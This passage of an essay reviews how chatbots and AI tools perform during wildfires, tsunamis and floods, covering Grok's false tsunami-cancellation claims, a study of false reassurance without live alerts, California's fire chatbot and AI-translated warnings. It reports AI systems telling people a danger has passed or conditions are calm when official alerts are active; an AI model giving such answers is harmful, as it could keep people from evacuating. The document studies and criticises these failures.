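Ordinary navigation services may not supply a safe route during a wildfire. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, an evacuation app that combines the user's position with fire perimeters and evacuation zones. In early tests, commercial routing services returned routes through areas the researchers had specified as off-limits. BEACON's routes avoided every active fire perimeter near one Colorado fire. When the app finds no safe route, it tells the user to call 911.

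The BEACON paper reports observations rather than success rates. BEACON does not yet use live data on shelter space. It treats evacuation zones as areas to avoid, and the paper doesn't explain how it routes someone who is already inside one.

### False cancellations during a tsunami warning

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's east coast led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. An SFGate report, republished as The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), compared chatbot answers with the official warning times. Hawaii's warning began at 2:43 pm. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, repeatedly told users that the authorities had cancelled it. One answer gave the cancellation time as 3:23 pm and added that "Hawaii is safe". The waves arrived that evening, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 pm. Four minutes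 after the false answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

People reported similar mistakes in Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google replied that its search updates quickly from fresh web content. But fresh content can be false too. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-generated videos of giant waves that filled social media within minutes of the alerts.

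Grok's false report of a cancellation included an agency, a place, a time and a reason. Such details make genuine warnings convincing, and they probably made the error convincing too. Anyone who believed it had a reason to stop evacuating. A chatbot should therefore require stronger evidence to report a cancellation than to repeat a warning.

The tsunami did no major damage. We can't tell how often the chatbots were wrong, because the evidence consists of answers that users noticed and shared. There is even less evidence from other disasters. During the Texas floods of July 2025, for example, the Arizona Daily Star reported on people asking Grok whom to blame. Those exchanges don't show how Grok would have advised someone near the river.

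### Calm replies during a real alert

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measures how often a model sounds calm when it can't see an official alert. The idea came from a flash flood warning in Tucson, when a version of Fadurudeen's own weather assistant that lacked alert data said there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

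In October 2026, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts and replayed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with or without the alert data. The test had 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. A reply counted as false reassurance if it denied the alert or described conditions as calm or free of threat.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Some danger reported with no alert |
|---|---|---|
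| Live alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Live alerts and basic instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, basic instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |

Without the alerts, the model often missed real danger and nearly always reported some danger on days when there was none. The level of danger it reported was therefore a poor guide to whether the homeowner should leave.

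Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not help. The model admitted this in only 12 of the 69 replies, and 31 others still sounded calm, up from 26. That increase could easily be due to chance, but a developer can't rely on a disclaimer to replace the missing data.

Live alerts also need careful handling. Most of the false alarms in the second row were minor. Adding one sentence that told the model to say plainly when there was no alert and not to invent urgency reduced the false alarms from 28 to 10. An early version of the data included ten tsunami warnings that were actually nationwide tests. The assistant did not check whether an alert was marked as a test, so it could have presented one to a user as real. Three requests in the first row also failed, probably because the replies exceeded a length limit, and those users would have received no guidance.

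The study covers one model, and Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, was the only person who labelled the replies. Fadurudeen also revised the categories after a first pass found false reassurance in 9.1% of the full assistant's replies, and the revision reduced that figure to zero. The study included almost no fire, hurricane or tornado alerts. The 38% rate may not apply to other chatbots, especially those that search the web, but live alerts made too large a difference to dismiss.

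The wording of a question can also affect a chatbot's accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports on six chatbots that answered 2,100 questions about same-day news in February 2026. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. The homeowner could easily introduce a false premise by writing, "They've lifted the order for my street, haven't they?"

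*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit, 2026) tested three openly available models on 40 emergency questions, each asked once in text and once as a recording. The people in the questions included a pregnant woman and someone with dementia. None of the models gave reliably consistent answers across the two formats. The test used clean recordings, without the noise of a real storm.

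Tests of live incidents are rare. The wildfire question set in *GeoRisk-RAG* (2026) has 449 questions, only three of which concern a particular fire.

### Official emergency chatbots

In May 2025, California launched Ask CAL FIRE, a chatbot for the state's fire agency. The governor's office promised emergency information in near-real time in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). About a month later, reporters tested the chatbot for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) by comparing its answers with official information and asking the same questions in different words.

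- Asked whether the Ranch Fire was contained, it gave a figure of 50% that was six days old. The fire was 85% contained by then.
- It listed supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag", a term on the website it drew from.
- It could not tell people about evacuation orders, and only sometimes knew who issues them.

The agency said it was working on improvements, so the chatbot may be better now. A deputy chief suggested that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the chatbot should say that there don't appear to be any. That answer is false reassurance unless the chatbot has just checked a complete list of orders. Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish between finding no alert and not having checked for one.

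R Street Institute's *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that live links to county evacuation data would have served people better. A current map would be more useful to the homeowner than out-of-date answers from a chatbot. A chatbot that could read the same map would be better still, because he could ask about his own street in his own language.

Other organisations have built emergency chatbots, but there is little evidence about how well they work. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*, the Red Cross used one called Clara to counter conspiracy theories during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing CrisisChat, which considers demand across the whole system when recommending flood shelters, so that it doesn't send everyone to the nearest one. The laboratory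 notes that many existing emergency chatbots offer only menus or canned replies. There seem to be no independent tests of power or water companies' chatbots during emergencies.

### AI-written and AI-translated warnings

AI can also help the officials who write warnings. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives a simulated example of a bad alert that tells people near a chemical leak to "initiate SIP protocols". A model could easily change that to "Go indoors and stay there".

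*Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings*, by the consultancy Guidehouse, describes a trial in which researchers told a model to include the five elements, following *The Warning Lexicon*, and keep to 90 or 360 characters. Instructions like these should make an alert more complete, but someone still has to tell the model where the danger is.

*CrisiText* (2025) trained models to write warnings, then scored the warnings by their similarity to good examples and by another model's judgement. Adding earlier messages about the same emergency to the training improved the results, but adding written guidelines did not. Similarity to a good example doesn't show that a reader would know what to do. Nobody seems to have counted the five elements in a large set of real AI-drafted alerts, as Olson and colleagues did for ordinary ones, so it is unknown whether AI makes alerts more complete.

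People may trust AI-written emergency messages too easily. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reports that people often found them more credible than human-written ones. In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect AI-generated graphic of dangerous winds from Hurricane Isaias. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, although experts believe many already do.

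Translation is further along. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the National Weather Service was using AI to translate forecasts and warnings into five languages. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* reports that some translations take 5 to 7 minutes instead of up to an hour, with accuracy scores above 95%.

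A high average score can still hide a serious error. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 people in Saragosa, Texas. The local Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the warning, but the literal translation failed because Spanish had no equivalent for the official term "warning". *CrisiLangs* (2026) tries to avoid such problems by training a model to write warnings directly in five languages, using examples that native speakers adapted.

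Only about a quarter of Weather Service forecast offices had joined the translation project by December 2025, and GAO found that the project had no measurable performance goals. It also doesn't cover evacuation orders, the message the homeowner most needs. Those orders come from state and local authorities, and from 2019 to 2024 these authorities sent most of their phone alerts only in English. A chatbot that translates the county's order accurately could therefore help some people straight away.

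### Whether asking a chatbot delays action

Asking a chatbot is a form of milling, but it could replace slower forms. If the alert left out its source or the time, a chatbot with live data could supply the missing detail in seconds. Without a chatbot, the homeowner might call a neighbour, try two websites and drive to the end of the road to look.

A chatbot could delay someone's evacuation by making it easy to keep asking questions. If it sounds calm because it has no access to the evacuation order, the person may stay at home.

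The National Academies' *Summaries of Research Results from DHS-Supported Principal Investigators* describes UCLA's simulated campus emergencies, in which students did not open the link in the alert and remembered only a few key words. The students hadn't asked for the alert, so someone who has typed a question may read more carefully. Still, the result is a good reason to put the instruction in the reply itself rather than behind a link.

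No study seems to have measured whether chatbots change how soon people evacuate. Researchers could test this in an evacuation drill with an alert that omits the zone's boundary or the route. They would randomly assign participants to use a chatbot with live data, a chatbot without it, or only their usual sources. They could then measure how long people took to leave, how many other sources they checked and whether they went the right way. They would also have to record whether people made the correct decision, because a false message that the evacuation was cancelled would also quickly end people's search for information.

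Until someone does this, the most reasonable guess is that a chatbot saves people time if it has the fact they are missing and delays them otherwise.

### A reply to the homeowner

Suppose the homeowner gives his address and writes, "I can smell smoke and there's a glow behind the ridge. Should I leave?" The chatbot can read the county's current evacuation map, and finds the order for the imaginary Marlow County fire. It could reply:

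> Leave now. At 2:40 PM, Marlow County Fire Service ordered everyone north of the Alder River to evacuate, and your address is in that zone. Drive south on Mill Road, which the fire could cut off by 3:30. The county's order is here. I can't confirm that the road is still open. If you can't get out, call 911.

The word "here" would link to the order. The reply has 59 words and takes about 15 seconds to read. It begins with the action because he already knows there is a fire. The agency's name and the time of the order let him judge whether to believe it. The sentence about his address tells him whether the order applies there, which a public alert would leave him to work out. The link comes after the instruction, so he can leave without opening it.

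The chatbot is uncertain only about the road, so a general statement that it may be wrong would weaken the whole order without telling him what to watch for. If he writes back to ask what to pack, the chatbot should tell him to go.

If the chatbot can't see any orders, it needs a different reply:

> Leave now, by a road that leads away from the glow. Don't wait for an official order. I can't see evacuation orders or road closures, but Marlow County posts them here. If you can't get out, call 911.

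This reply relies on what he can see and smell. He may leave because of a fire that never reaches his house, but an unnecessary drive usually does much less harm than staying too long. The advice is riskier if the only road out leads towards the fire, and the chatbot can't check whether it does. The chatbot shouldn't say it has found no evacuation order, because he could easily take that to mean none exists.
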